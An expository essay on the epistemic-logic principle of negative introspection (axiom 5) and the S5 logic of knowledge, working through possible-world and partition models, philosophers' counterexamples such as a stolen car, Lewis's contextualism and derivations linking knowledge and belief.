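# Negative introspection and the S5 account of knowledge: philosophers' objections and the case for its use in computer science and economics

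## Possible worlds, partitions and the axioms of S5

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Philosophers founded it in the 1950s and early 1960s, and computer scientists and economists now do much of the work in it. One of its most disputed principles is negative introspection, which holds that whoever does not know something knows that she does not know it. If Kp means "the agent knows that p" and ¬ means "not", the principle is written ¬Kp → K¬Kp. Logicians call it axiom 5.

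Negative introspection seems to fail in the following case. A traveller is sure that her train leaves at 9:15, as it has for years, but overnight the operator moved the departure to 9:05. She does not know that the train leaves at 9:15, since nobody can know a falsehood. But she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, and if asked, she would say that she knew when the train left.

San's *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* finds a near-unanimous consensus among philosophers against negative introspection and quotes the logician Wesley Holliday, who calls its rejection "universal among epistemologists". Even Jaakko Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker reject it, though they defend positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.

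Computer scientists and economists routinely use S5, which has negative introspection as an axiom. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), a paper hostile to S5, calls it by far the most prominent epistemic logic in the literature. In artificial intelligence, *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) acknowledges that many axiomatisations of knowledge exist, but adopts S5 for agents that plan around what they and others know. Economists arrive at the same logic through partitions, which divide the possible states of affairs into non-overlapping cells. This practice goes back to Robert Aumann's work of 1976. Crescenzi writes in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (2023) that it is still customary, although some economists have criticised negative introspection as too strong.

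### Worlds and accessibility

A possible world is one way things could be, complete in every respect relevant to the question at hand. In a poker game, the worlds are the ways the cards could be distributed among the players. The fewer worlds an agent considers possible, the more she knows, as Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995).

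Which worlds stay open depends on the world the agent is actually in, so a model includes a relation between worlds as well as the worlds themselves. World v is accessible from world w, for a given agent, when everything she knows in w is true in v. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic I*, calls this the most neutral reading, because it leaves open how she came to know what she knows. The truth condition for K is then:

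> Kp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world accessible from w.

Half of this is automatic. If p is false in some accessible world, the agent cannot know p in w, because everything she knows in w is true in every accessible world. The other half, that she knows whatever is true in all the accessible worlds, is an assumption, and Holliday (2018), in *Epistemic Logic and Epistemology*, points out that some theories of knowledge do not fit it. On this assumption, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what she knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Logical omniscience holds in all models of this sort, whatever the accessibility relation, so most of S5's rivals share it, and the dispute over axiom 5 is not about it.

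Holliday also warns against reading "accessible" as "the agent considers it possible". A spymaster who has trusted a spy for years may never consider it possible that the spy has defected, but it does not follow that he knows the spy is loyal. A world where the spy has defected is still accessible for him, because everything he knows is true there.

A small model from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how the definitions work. Zoe wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog, which gives four possible worlds. She cannot see the yard but has acute hearing, the hen always clucks, and the dog never barks. So she can tell the worlds with a hen from those without one, but she can never tell whether there is a dog.

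| World | Hen? | Dog? | Worlds accessible to Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | w₁, w₂ |
| w₂ | yes | no | w₁, w₂ |
| w₃ | no | yes | w₃, w₄ |
| w₄ | no | no | w₃, w₄ |

Suppose that in fact there is a hen and no dog, so that w₂ is the actual world. The truth condition settles what Zoe knows there:

- She knows there is a hen, because there is one in both w₁ and w₂.
- She does not know there is a dog, because w₂ is accessible and has no dog in it.
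- She knows that she knows about the hen. The same two worlds are accessible from w₁ as from w₂, so she knows about the hen in both.
- She knows that she does not know there is a dog. In w₁ there is a dog, but w₂ is accessible from w₁ too, so she lacks the knowledge there as well.

The last item is an instance of negative introspection. It holds because, in every world Zoe leaves open at w₂, she leaves open the same worlds as she does at w₂.

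### Four axioms and what they require

Each principle in the table below corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation. The principle holds for every proposition, no matter which facts hold at which worlds, exactly when the relation meets that condition.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| T (factivity) | Kp → p | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
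| 4 (positive introspection) | Kp → KKp | Transitive: if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Euclidean: if u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u |
| Symmetry axiom | p → K¬K¬p | Symmetric: if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v |

According to the symmetry axiom, if p is true, the agent knows that she cannot rule p out. Textbooks usually label the axiom B, a letter that also stands for belief.

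The match between axiom 5 and the Euclidean condition is the least obvious of the four. Suppose the relation is Euclidean and the agent does not know p in w. Then p is false in some world v accessible from w. If u is any world accessible from w, the Euclidean condition makes v accessible from u, so she does not know p in u either. Since this holds for every such u, she knows in w that she does not know p. Now suppose the condition fails, so that some u and v are accessible from w but v is not accessible from u. Let p be true everywhere except in v. Then she does not know p in w, but she does know it in u. Since u is accessible from w, she does not know in w that she does not know p.

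S5 is the logic with closure under known implication (whoever knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q), axiom T and axiom 5. Its models are those in which accessibility is an equivalence relation, meaning reflexive, symmetric and transitive at once. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, remark that it is not hard to get there from the reflexive and Euclidean conditions alone. It takes two steps:

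1. *Symmetry.* Let v be accessible from w. By reflexivity w is accessible from w as well. So v and w are both accessible from w, and the Euclidean condition makes w accessible from v.
2. *Transitivity.* Let v be accessible from w, and u from v. By step 1, w is accessible from v. So w and u are both accessible from v, and the Euclidean condition makes u accessible from w.

Anyone who accepts T and 5 therefore gets the other two axioms whether she wants them or not. The symmetry axiom also follows directly, without any talk of worlds:

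1. K¬p → ¬p (axiom T, for ¬p)
2. p → ¬K¬p (line 1, contraposed)
3. ¬K¬p → K¬K¬p (axiom 5, for ¬p)
4. p → K¬K¬p (lines 2 and 3)

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two lines, since an agent cannot know that something true is false. The contentious step is line 3, which goes from a fact about the world, that p, to something the agent knows about herself.

The strength of this result is easier to see in an equivalent form. Substituting ¬p for p in line 4 and contraposing turns the symmetry axiom into ¬K¬Kp → p. If, for all the agent knows, she knows p, then p is true. For all the traveller knows, she knows that her train leaves at 9:15. The symmetry axiom would then imply that it does leave at 9:15, whatever the operator did overnight.

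Conversely, San notes that the symmetry axiom and positive introspection together yield axiom 5. Given T and 4, axiom 5 is therefore equivalent to the symmetry axiom. Hintikka rejected axiom 5 on the ground that accessibility is not symmetric. Keeping T and 4 without axiom 5 gives the logic S4, whose models have a reflexive and transitive accessibility relation.

A weaker version of negative introspection says that whoever does not know p *could* know that she does not know it. San considers this principle alongside the matching version of positive introspection, on which whoever knows p could know that she knows it. San proves that, given factivity and standard background assumptions, these two seemingly harmless principles together entail both of the original ones. The proof hardly depends on what "could" means. A critic of axiom 5 who accepts its weaker version therefore has to reject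 the weaker version of positive introspection.

### States, events and partitions

Economists write the same theory in the language of sets. They call worlds states, write Ω for the set of all states, and call any set of states an event. An event E holds at state ω when ω belongs to E. The set P(ω) contains the states that the agent has not ruled out at ω, in other words the states accessible from ω. The agent knows E at ω when every state in P(ω) lies inside E, so the event "the agent knows E" is

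K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

With ¬ for the complement of a set, the axioms become inclusions between events:

- Axiom T: K(E) ⊆ E
- Axiom 4: K(E) ⊆ K(K(E))
- Axiom 5: ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E))
- Symmetry axiom: E ⊆ K(¬K(¬E))

The sets P(ω) partition Ω, with each state ω in the cell P(ω), exactly when T and 5 hold for every event.

Suppose first that T and 5 hold. Then accessibility is an equivalence relation. Each ω lies in P(ω), so the sets P(ω) together cover Ω. If P(ω) and P(ω′) share a state ω″, then by symmetry and transitivity the same states are accessible from ω, ω″ and ω′, so P(ω) = P(ω′). Distinct sets therefore never overlap.

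For the converse, suppose the sets P(ω) form a partition and each state ω lies in P(ω). The agent knows E exactly when her cell lies inside E, so K(E) is the union of the cells inside E. This union is contained in E, which gives axiom T. The remaining cells make up ¬K(E). If the true state is in one of them, the agent's whole cell lies inside ¬K(E), so she knows that she does not know E, as axiom 5 requires.

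Crescenzi adapts an example from the economist John Geanakoplos in which an agent has no partition. The example has two states and two people, Carol and Bob.

| State | P for Carol | P for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁} |
| ω₂ | {ω₁, ω₂} | {ω₁, ω₂} |

Bob's two sets overlap but are not equal, so they do not form a partition. If E = {ω₁}, Bob knows E only at ω₁, so K(E) = {ω₁} and ¬K(E) = {ω₂}. Axiom 5 would require him to know ¬K(E) at ω₂, but he does not, because at ω₂ he has not ruled out ω₁.

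Crescenzi treats this as a lapse of rationality. Bob could have reasoned that if he were in ω₁ he would know it, that he does not know it, and that he must therefore be in ω₂. His sets would then have become {ω₁} and {ω₂}, which form a partition, and he would have learned the state of the world purely by attending to his own ignorance. Carol knows only that one of the two states obtains, yet she satisfies axiom 5, so being introspective in this sense has little to do with being well informed.

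The traveller has the same diagram as Bob. Let ω₁ be the state in which her train leaves at 9:15 and ω₂ the state in which the operator has moved it. She knows the departure time in ω₁ but not in ω₂, where everything she does know is compatible with ω₁. Bob's reasoning would help her if she could begin it, but its first premise is "I do not know that the train leaves at 9:15", which she has no reason to accept. It seems wrong to blame her failure on careless thinking. The same violation of axiom 5 can be a missed inference in one application and an honest mistake in another, and the formal model does not distinguish them.

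Defenders of the axiom usually have in mind agents who miss no inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Vincent Hendricks, likens axiom 5 to a closed-world assumption, on which the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of her own information. It is natural to assume this of the hyper-rational agents studied in game theory and computer science.

The same encyclopedia entry has a "Partition Principle", which is easy to confuse with the S5 partition but is much weaker. Under this principle, any propositional attitude, such as knowing or believing, divides the worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. Bob satisfies it, since at ω₁ his knowledge divides the states into {ω₁} and the rest, and at ω₂ it excludes nothing. But he has no single division of Ω that serves at both states, and only T and 5 together guarantee one.

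Whether accessibility is an equivalence relation depends on how the modeller interprets it. Pacuit contrasts the neutral reading with definitions in terms of something more basic. On the philosopher David Lewis's definition, one world is accessible from another if the agent has the same experiences and memories in both. For a poker player, the definition might instead require holding the same cards, and for a processor, being in the same local state. Such definitions make accessibility reflexive, symmetric and transitive, because sameness in any respect has all three properties. Holliday similarly finds symmetry plausible for sameness of experience but questionable for accessibility in the neutral sense. Lewis's full account may still not validate axiom 5, because it also lets the context of a conversation affect what counts as knowledge. Philosophers disagree about which introspection principles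 hold on that account, and Salow, in *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge*, concludes that it does not validate them.

### The same principle for belief

Negative introspection for belief is a separate principle, ¬Bp → B¬Bp, where Bp means "the agent believes that p". Under this principle, an agent who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it. This is less demanding than negative introspection for knowledge, because whether the traveller believes that her train leaves at 9:15 depends only on her state of mind, while whether she knows it also depends on whether the train does leave then.

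A second relation can model her case by linking each state to the states compatible with what she *believes*. She is equally sure of 9:15 in both states, so ω₁ is the only state compatible with her beliefs, whichever state she is in. This relation is transitive and Euclidean, and some state is always accessible, so it meets the conditions for KD45, the usual logic of belief, in which beliefs are consistent and fully introspective but may be mistaken. Her belief is mistaken in ω₂, where the operator has moved the train, so ω₂ is not accessible from itself and the relation is not reflexive. The traveller satisfies negative introspection for belief there, although she violates it for knowledge.

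The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative introspection as quite controversial for belief as well as knowledge, because it places very high demands on both. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, like many others, use KD45 for belief and S5 for knowledge.

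## Errors a person cannot detect

The main objection to negative introspection is that people make mistakes they have no way of noticing. Dana parks her car on a street and goes to work. While she is there, a thief drives the car away, and nobody tells her. She does not know that the car is where she left it, because it is not there. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, and if a colleague asked where the car was, she would name the street without hesitating.

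Like the traveller with the old timetable, Dana need not have missed any inference. Whether she knows where her car is depends partly on what has happened across town, which she cannot learn by introspection.

Some philosophers once attributed such errors to a kind of inattention. John Cook Wilson, Oxford's professor of logic from 1889 to 1915, granted that a person in error does not know and is unaware of not knowing. But he described this person's consciousness as partly "unawakened", as Timothy Williamson (2022) recounts in *Where Did It Come From?*. Cook Wilson's pupil H. A. Prichard went further and held that people can always tell their knowledge from mere belief. Dana is a counterexample to Prichard's claim, and Cook Wilson's diagnosis does not fit her either, since she could be fully alert and still be wrong about the car.

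### A good world and a bad world

Two worlds are enough to model the case. In the good world the car is where Dana left it, and in the bad world the thief has taken it. Everything at her desk is the same in both worlds.

| World | Is the car where she left it? | Worlds accessible to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | good |
| Bad | no | good, bad |

The good world is accessible from the bad one because everything Dana knows in the bad world is also true in the good one, including that she parked on that street, that she locked the doors and that the keys are in her bag. The bad world is not accessible from the good one, because in the good world she knows that the car is where she left it, and in the bad world this is false.

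Let p be the proposition that the car is where she left it. Axiom 5 fails at the bad world:

- She does not know p there, because the bad world is accessible from itself and p is false in it.
- To know that she does not know p, she would have to lack this knowledge in every world accessible from the bad one. The good world is one of these, and in the good world she knows p.

So ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp are both true. The symmetry axiom also fails in the bad world. The car is gone there, but Dana does not know that she cannot rule this out, because for all she knows she is in the good world, where she can rule it out.

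Accessibility is still reflexive and transitive here, so factivity and positive introspection both hold. A philosopher can therefore accept the objection and keep positive introspection, as Hintikka and Stalnaker do. Williamson argues against positive introspection too, from the limits of perception. San reports that philosophers almost unanimously reject axiom 5, but they include people who agree on little else about higher-order knowledge.

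### Deriving the failure from two premises

A model shows only that a description is consistent. The model above makes a substantial assumption, that Dana knows where her car is when all is well. Williamson made this assumption central to his treatment of scepticism in chapter 8 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His examples are sceptical scenarios, such as being a brain in a vat to which a computer feeds false experiences. In the good case things are as they appear, and in the bad case they appear the same way but are not as they appear. San quotes his remark that part of what makes the bad case bad is that "one cannot know just how bad one's case is".

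San turns this into a derivation that makes no mention of worlds. Let b be the proposition that the agent is in the bad case. There are two premises:

- b → ¬Kb. Whoever is in the bad case does not know that she is.
- K(¬b → K¬b). The agent knows that if she is not in the bad case, she knows that she is not.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. K(¬b → K¬b) (premise)
2. K(¬K¬b → b) (line 1, with the conditional contraposed)
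3. K¬K¬b → Kb (line 2, by closure under known implication)
4. b → ¬Kb (premise)
5. b → ¬K¬K¬b (lines 3 and 4)
6. b → ¬K¬b (factivity)

By lines 5 and 6, an agent in the bad case does not know that she is not in it, and does not know that she does not know this. For Dana, let b be the proposition that a thief has taken her car without her noticing. Suppose she knew that she did not know her car was safe. Since she would know it was safe if it were, she could conclude that a thief had taken it. But she has not noticed the theft, so she does not know that it happened. She therefore cannot know that she does not know her car is safe.

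Even people who are not sceptics can doubt the premise about the good case. Dana's car might still be there only because the thieves who emptied the street that morning ran out of time. Many philosophers would deny that she then knows her car is safe, so it is not generally true that she knows whenever there has been no theft. San therefore restricts the claim to suitable conditions. The objection to axiom 5 needs only a weaker premise, that Dana knows where her car is in at least one world accessible from the bad one. If there is such a world, then for all she knows in the bad world, she knows where her car is, though in fact she does not.

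### Whether indistinguishable worlds must be accessible both ways

A natural argument supports adding the missing arrow from the good world to the bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea behind S5 models is that if one cannot tell *a* from *b*, neither can one tell *b* from *a*. Dana cannot tell the two worlds apart, so if that makes the good world accessible from the bad one, it should also make the bad world accessible from the good one.

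Williamson accepts that indiscriminability is symmetric but denies that accessibility is the same relation. To discriminate between two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. Since the first rod differs from the second exactly when the second differs from the first, it makes no difference which of them comes first in the comparison. With accessibility the order does matter, because one of the two worlds is the one the agent is in, while the other is a world she merely thinks of under some description. There are then two propositions for her to know or not know:

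- In the bad world, the relevant proposition is "the case I am in is not the good case". This is true, but Dana does not know it.
- In the good world, the relevant proposition is "the case I am in is not the bad case". This is true too, and Dana knows it, or is at least in a position to.

The answers need not agree, and they differ because Dana knows more in the good world than in the bad one. This reply rebuts an argument for symmetry, but it doesn't prove that she has knowledge in the good world. That claim rests on the ordinary judgement that people usually know where they have parked, which is more secure than any axiom about self-knowledge.

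### Hintikka's argument from knowing more

Hintikka reached the same conclusion in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) without using a case of error. Arló-Costa quotes the passage in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of Vincent Hendricks's book of the same title. Hintikka argues that nothing I know excludes my knowing more than I do now, so a state of affairs in which I know more is an alternative to my present one. But the extra knowledge may well be incompatible with something that is still possible as far as I know at present. My present state therefore need not be an alternative to the better-informed one, so the relation of being an alternative is not symmetric.

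This argument may not concern the relation used in the models above. Hintikka's alternatives were "model sets" rather than complete worlds. A model set is a set of sentences that obeys certain rules of consistency and may leave most questions open. In a language with three basic sentences P, Q and R, the set containing P alone is a model set. One of Hintikka's rules is that if a set contains Kp, so does every alternative to it. There is no parallel rule for ¬Kp, so a set can have an alternative in which the agent knows more.

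The rule for Kp alone does not distinguish Hintikka's relation from accessibility. If Dana knows p in w, and positive introspection holds, she also knows Kp in w, so Kp is true in every world accessible from w. On either approach, what an agent knows in a world she also knows in every alternative to it. Hintikka's later statements are even closer to the neutral reading of accessibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quotes a 2007 statement in which he divides all scenarios into those compatible with what he knows and those incompatible with it.

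It does matter whether the descriptions are complete. A partial description can leave open whether Zoe, the listener from the earlier example, knows that there is no dog in the yard, and someone can then extend it by adding that she does. A possible world settles whether she knows it. Suppose that she does not know it in w but does know it in some world accessible from w. Then in w she does not know that she does not know it, which violates axiom 5. Applied to complete worlds, Hintikka's premise that nothing a person knows excludes his knowing more is therefore itself a denial of negative introspection, and a defender of S5 will not accept it.

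She can support her refusal with Zoe, who knows that she cannot see the yard and that the dog never barks. Zoe could have known more by looking over the fence, but she knows that she has not looked, so no world in which she has looked is accessible to her. Arló-Costa also judges that Hintikka's argument suits partial states of affairs better than worlds. For complete worlds, we need a reason to think that an ignorant agent sometimes has an accessible world in which she is not ignorant, and the theft example provides that reason.

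Liu (2013), in *What Epistemic Models Cannot Be*, challenges Hintikka's logic on this point. Bill asks Ann whether she knows that Lee Harvey Oswald planned and carried out the Kennedy assassination alone. Both follow the rule of asserting only what they know, and both answer as fully as they can. Ann cannot answer yes, so Bill infers that she does not know. Liu argues that Ann can infer this too, by noticing that she cannot say yes. She then knows that she does not know, as axiom 5 requires.

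Liu concludes that an agent who satisfies S4 but not S5 cannot both be aware of her present epistemic state (the set of worlds accessible to her) and know what her epistemic state would be in every other world. An agent who did both could work out which worlds would have put her in her present state and rule out the rest. Crescenzi recommended the same reasoning to Bob.

This is persuasive about Ann, who can recognise her ignorance. But Dana, whose car has been stolen, wrongly believes she knows that it is where she left it. If Bill asks her whether she knows this, she sincerely says yes. She has broken the rule about assertion without realising it, so she has no silence to reason from. In the model, her epistemic state in the bad world is the set containing both worlds, and she is in that state only in the bad world. If she were aware of being in that state, she could tell from her desk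 that the car had been stolen. She cannot, so Liu's assumption that an agent is aware of her own epistemic state is false of her.

### Denying knowledge in the good world

A sceptic can restore axiom 5 by making the bad world accessible from the good one, so that the two worlds form a single cell of a partition. In both worlds, Dana then does not know where her car is, and she knows that she does not know. But this means she loses her knowledge in the good world, even though the car is where she thinks it is and nothing has gone wrong.

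The loss of knowledge extends far beyond parked cars. Suppose an agent knows p in world w, and there is a world v where p is false and everything she knows in v is true in w. Then w is accessible from v, and by symmetry v is accessible from w. Since p is false in v, she does not know p in w, which contradicts the assumption. So in an S5 model, an agent knows only what she could not be undetectably wrong about in any world of the model. If the model includes every way people can be deceived, she may know little more than logic and how things seem to her.

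Whether Zoe knows that there is a hen depends on which worlds the modeller includes. In the original four worlds, there is clucking only where there is a hen, so she knows that there is a hen when she hears clucking. The modeller could add a fifth world, in which the yard is empty and a neighbour is playing a recording of clucking. Everything Zoe knows in this world is also true in the world with a hen and no dog, so that world is possible for her. If accessibility is symmetric, the recording is also possible for her when a real hen is clucking, and she no longer knows that there is a hen, even though neither her hearing nor the hen has changed.

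Holliday notes in *Epistemic Logic and Epistemology* that someone who denies that accessibility must always be symmetric can still use a symmetric model where this suits the agent. Williamson likewise defends partitions as an idealisation for studying what agents fail to communicate to one another, where it makes sense to ignore what each agent fails to know about herself. He complains that outside philosophy the idealisation has become dogma, and that the formal theorists who rely on it have never properly confronted its sceptical consequences.

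Accepting scepticism does not make axiom 5 true of ordinary people. In the symmetric model, Dana knows that she does not know where her car is, but in the story she believes that she does know. If scepticism is true, this belief is mistaken in the good world as well as the bad one, so in both worlds she does not know that she does not know. Axiom 5 then holds only for agents who have accepted the sceptic's conclusion. Salow finds it fairly natural to say that people who have encountered sceptical worries know that they do not really know, but most people who park cars are not thinking about such worries.

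### Possibilities that speakers ignore

David Lewis proposed a theory on which everyday claims to know are often true but scepticism seems irresistible once someone raises it. According to his "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), a person knows p when her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that the people ascribing the knowledge are properly ignoring. Her evidence is the whole of her experience, and it eliminates a possibility if her experience would be different there. Some possibilities cannot be properly ignored. They include:

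- the world the subject is actually in
- the worlds compatible with what she believes
- the worlds to which the speakers are attending
- any world that resembles one of these in a salient way

This theory is a form of contextualism, because what "know" picks out depends on the context of the people using the word.

If the speakers are not thinking about theft, Lewis's theory reproduces the model of Dana's case exactly. In the good world she believes that all is well, so the only possibility that counts is the good world. In the bad world, the bad world also counts, because she is in it and her experience does not eliminate it. So the good world is accessible from the bad one, but not vice versa. Several commentators, including Williamson, had taken Lewis to be committed to S5, and Lewis himself at first expected his theory to validate it. Stalnaker told Salow that Lewis came to find negative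 introspection implausible while presenting early versions of the paper. Around the same time, Lewis added the long discussion of why the subject's own world always counts.

Salow also shows that without that rule, if the speakers' context alone fixed which worlds count, both introspection principles would hold but factivity, the principle that only truths can be known, would fail. With the bad world left out, only the good world would be accessible from the bad one, and Dana would "know" that her car was there after the thief had taken it. That relation gives a good account of what she believes, but not of what she knows.

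A surprising result follows from the full theory. Once the speakers attend to the theft, the bad world counts as a possibility wherever Dana is. Her experience does not eliminate it in the good world either, so it becomes accessible from there and the counterexample vanishes. Salow proves in general that axiom 5 holds at every world the speakers are not ignoring, provided that the agent always knows what she believes. The proof takes four steps:

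1. Let w be a world the speakers are not ignoring, and suppose the agent does not know p in w. Then p is false in some world v that is accessible from w.
2. The world v counts as a possibility in w for one of four reasons: it is w itself, it is compatible with her beliefs, the speakers are attending to it, or it resembles a world that counts for one of those reasons.
3. Let u be any world accessible from w. Her beliefs are the same in u as in w, the speakers are the same, and they are attending to w. So whichever reason made v count in w makes it count in u.
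4. Her experience is the same in all three worlds, so v is accessible from u, and she does not know p in u. Since this holds for every such u, she knows in w that she does not know p.

On this theory, counterexamples to axiom 5 occur only in possibilities that the speakers are ignoring. Yet it seems obvious that people can discuss Dana's stolen car and say truly that she does not know that she does not know where it is. Salow tests a reply on a similar case, in which Soraya tells people that the wall in the next room is red. They know that the lighting there is unreliable, and they conclude that she does not know the colour and does not know that she does not know it.

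A Lewisian can answer that the case involves two standards for knowledge. Soraya's own standard does not normally require a person to check the lighting. She fails to meet even this standard, because the lighting in that room is unreliable, and she does not know that she fails to meet it. Her listeners' standard requires a person to rule out misleading light wherever she is, and Soraya can tell that she has not done so. Salow suggests that the embedded "know" in "Soraya does not know that she does not know" refers to knowledge by Soraya's standard, much as "fun" in "Soraya thinks that roller-coasters are fun" refers to what is fun for her. The listeners are then right about Soraya, but their sentence uses "know" for two different relations, and axiom 5 still holds for the relation that they themselves mean by "know".

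This defence has problems. The comparison with "fun" works well for "thinks" but less well for "knows", since people who hate roller-coasters do not say "Soraya knows that roller-coasters are fun". The defence also makes the meaning of "know" shift between people whose standards seem the same. Someone stole Salow's bicycle when he was ten, so in almost any conversation he takes it for granted that bicycle thefts occur. If that made every possible theft relevant, he would speak falsely whenever he said that somebody knew where her bicycle was.

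Salow also suggests counting a possibility as ignored if the speakers regard it as abnormal, even when they are talking about it. Counterexamples to axiom 5 then occur only in abnormal worlds. This is much easier to accept, since reasonable beliefs usually do amount to knowledge in normal circumstances. Salow admits, however, that nobody has said precisely what "normal" means here.

Axiom 5 remains invalid on either suggestion, and Salow calls it "non-negotiably false". A thief has still taken Dana's car, and by her own standard she still does not know that she does not know where it is. The second suggestion does yield a restricted principle that a user of S5 might welcome, namely that negative introspection holds as long as nothing abnormal goes wrong. An engineer who leaves faulty sensors out of a model relies on this kind of restriction.

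### Whether she could have known

Dana did not know that she was ignorant, but she could have known. If a neighbour had phoned to tell her about the theft, she would have realised that she did not know the car was where she left it. This suggests replacing axiom 5 with a weaker version, ¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp, where ◇ means "it is possible that".

San describes a case that gives the weaker principle some appeal. Members of a bomb squad sit at separate terminals. If only some enter a code, or if they enter different codes, the bomb explodes. If they all enter the same wrong code, the terminals shut down temporarily, and if nobody enters anything, nothing happens. Headquarters sends everyone a code over an open channel and then withdraws it as unreliable. If headquarters also sends the withdrawal over the open channel, they all wait. If it sends the withdrawal to each member privately, each assumes that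 the others still trust the code and will enter it, so they all enter it to prevent an explosion.

In the open case, but not the private one, the squad has common knowledge of their ignorance: everyone knows that nobody knows the code, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. One explanation of how such common knowledge is possible starts from each member's ability to know that she herself does not know the code. A parallel explanation of common knowledge of facts relies on the weaker version of positive introspection, Kp → ◇KKp.

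San's proof that the two weaker principles together entail the full ones has two stages. Mp abbreviates ¬K¬p, "for all the agent knows, p", so weak negative introspection applied to ¬p is Mp → ◇KMp. The first stage is to prove p → KKMp. Suppose instead that p is true and KKMp is false, and let q be p ∧ ¬KKMp.

1. Since q is true, the agent cannot know that it is false, so Mq.
2. Weak negative introspection gives ◇KMq.
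3. Two applications of weak positive introspection turn this into ◇◇◇KKKMq.
4. In the possibility that line 3 describes, KKKMq is true. Because q is a conjunction, KKKMp and KKKM¬KKMp are true there as well.
5. By the definition of M, M¬KKMp is equivalent to ¬KKKMp. So KKK¬KKKMp is true there, and by factivity ¬KKKMp is too.
6. KKKMp and ¬KKKMp contradict each other. No contradiction is possible, so p → KKMp must hold.

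The full principles now follow quickly.

7. By factivity, p → KMp. This is the symmetry axiom, and it is equivalent to MKp → p.
8. Since MKp → p is a theorem, it also holds under two knowledge operators: KKMKp → KKp.
9. Putting Kp in place of p in the result of the first stage gives Kp → KKMKp.
10. Lines 8 and 9 give Kp → KKp, which is positive introspection. Together with the symmetry axiom it yields axiom 5.

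San compares this with a theorem due to Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch. It says that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known, because nobody can know a proposition of the form "p, and I do not know p". In both proofs, a modest claim about what can be known implies a much stronger one when applied to a proposition about the limits of someone's knowledge.

The result leaves open which of the two weak principles is false. Defenders of positive introspection must reject the weak negative principle, since on natural readings of ◇ they already accept the weak positive one. The proof suggests where the negative principle fails for them. Let q be the proposition that a thief has taken Dana's car and that she does not know that she knows she cannot rule this out. In the bad world q is true, so she does not know that q is false. But given positive introspection, she could not know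 that she does not know that q is false. A call from the neighbour would not help, because it would make q false.

Critics of positive introspection can still accept weak negative introspection without accepting axiom 5, because the weak principle alone does not entail it. San shows this by extending the two-world model into an infinite chain, in which each added world has access to itself and the one before it. In the first added world, next to the bad world, the agent knows that things have gone wrong but does not know that she knows it. Axiom 5 still fails at the bad world, but there is now a possible world in which the agent knows about her ignorance. Positive introspection also fails in the chain.

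To refute the weak negative principle directly, a critic would need a bad case that nobody in it could know they were in, but such a case is hard to find. A brain in a vat might have reliable senses, and a brain with unreliable senses might still learn the truth by divine revelation. San warns against defining a bad case as one in which the agent does not know that she is in a bad case, because that definition is suspect for the same reasons as the liar paradox.

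If ◇ means "for all the agent knows", the weak principle is much easier to refute. Suppose a person in a vat does not believe that she is in a vat, and knows that she does not believe it. She then knows that she does not know that she is in a vat, so her knowing it is incompatible with what she knows. The sceptical derivation therefore works against this version of the principle. Neither reading helps a user of S5 much, since partition models require agents to actually know that they are ignorant, and the mere possibility of such knowledge is not enough.

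San also draws a conclusion about introspection, which can be treated as a procedure that searches a store of everything a person takes herself to know and always returns a verdict, "known" or "not known". If the full introspection principles do not hold, and if what the procedure reveals can always become knowledge, then the procedure must sometimes return the wrong verdict. This limit comes from logic, so it would apply even to creatures far better at introspection than humans. Dana's search, for example, finds the street where she parked and returns "known", because nothing in the store changed when the thief drove away.

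## What follows when belief is added

Dana does not know where her car is, but she believes that she knows. Axiom 5 concerns only knowledge, so it does not rule out that belief by itself. Many models also include an operator for belief, using S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. In such a logic, a few plausible principles connecting the two operators are enough to prove that nobody is ever in Dana's position.

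### Two short proofs

Besides axiom 5, the proofs use three premises:

- Knowledge implies belief: Kp → Bp.
- Beliefs are consistent: Bp → ¬B¬p.
- Whoever believes p believes that she knows p: Bp → BKp.

The last premise is false of belief in the weak everyday sense, since a person can believe that it will rain tomorrow without believing that she knows it will. The premise is meant for full conviction, because someone who is convinced of p takes herself to know it. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* (Klein, Roy and Gratzl 2018) compares this attitude to what the logician Wolfgang Lenzen called being convinced (*überzeugt sein*).

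The first proof does not need that premise. Suppose that the agent does not know p.

1. ¬Kp (supposition)
2. K¬Kp (line 1, by axiom 5)
3. B¬Kp (line 2, since knowledge implies belief)
4. ¬BKp (line 3, since beliefs are consistent)

So ¬Kp implies ¬BKp, and contraposing gives BKp → Kp. Nobody can wrongly believe that she knows something.

The second proof adds one step. If Bp, then BKp by the last premise, and so Kp by the result just proved. Every belief is therefore knowledge. Since knowledge also implies belief, the two operators are equivalent, and by factivity nobody has a false belief.

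The first result is weaker but harder to avoid, because it also holds for weak belief. Suppose "believes" means "thinks more likely than not". A coherent person never thinks both a proposition and its negation more likely than not, and a person who knows something presumably thinks it more likely than not. Both premises then hold, and with axiom 5 they imply that people who don't know something never think it more likely than not that they know it. But Dana does think this very likely, despite lacking the knowledge.

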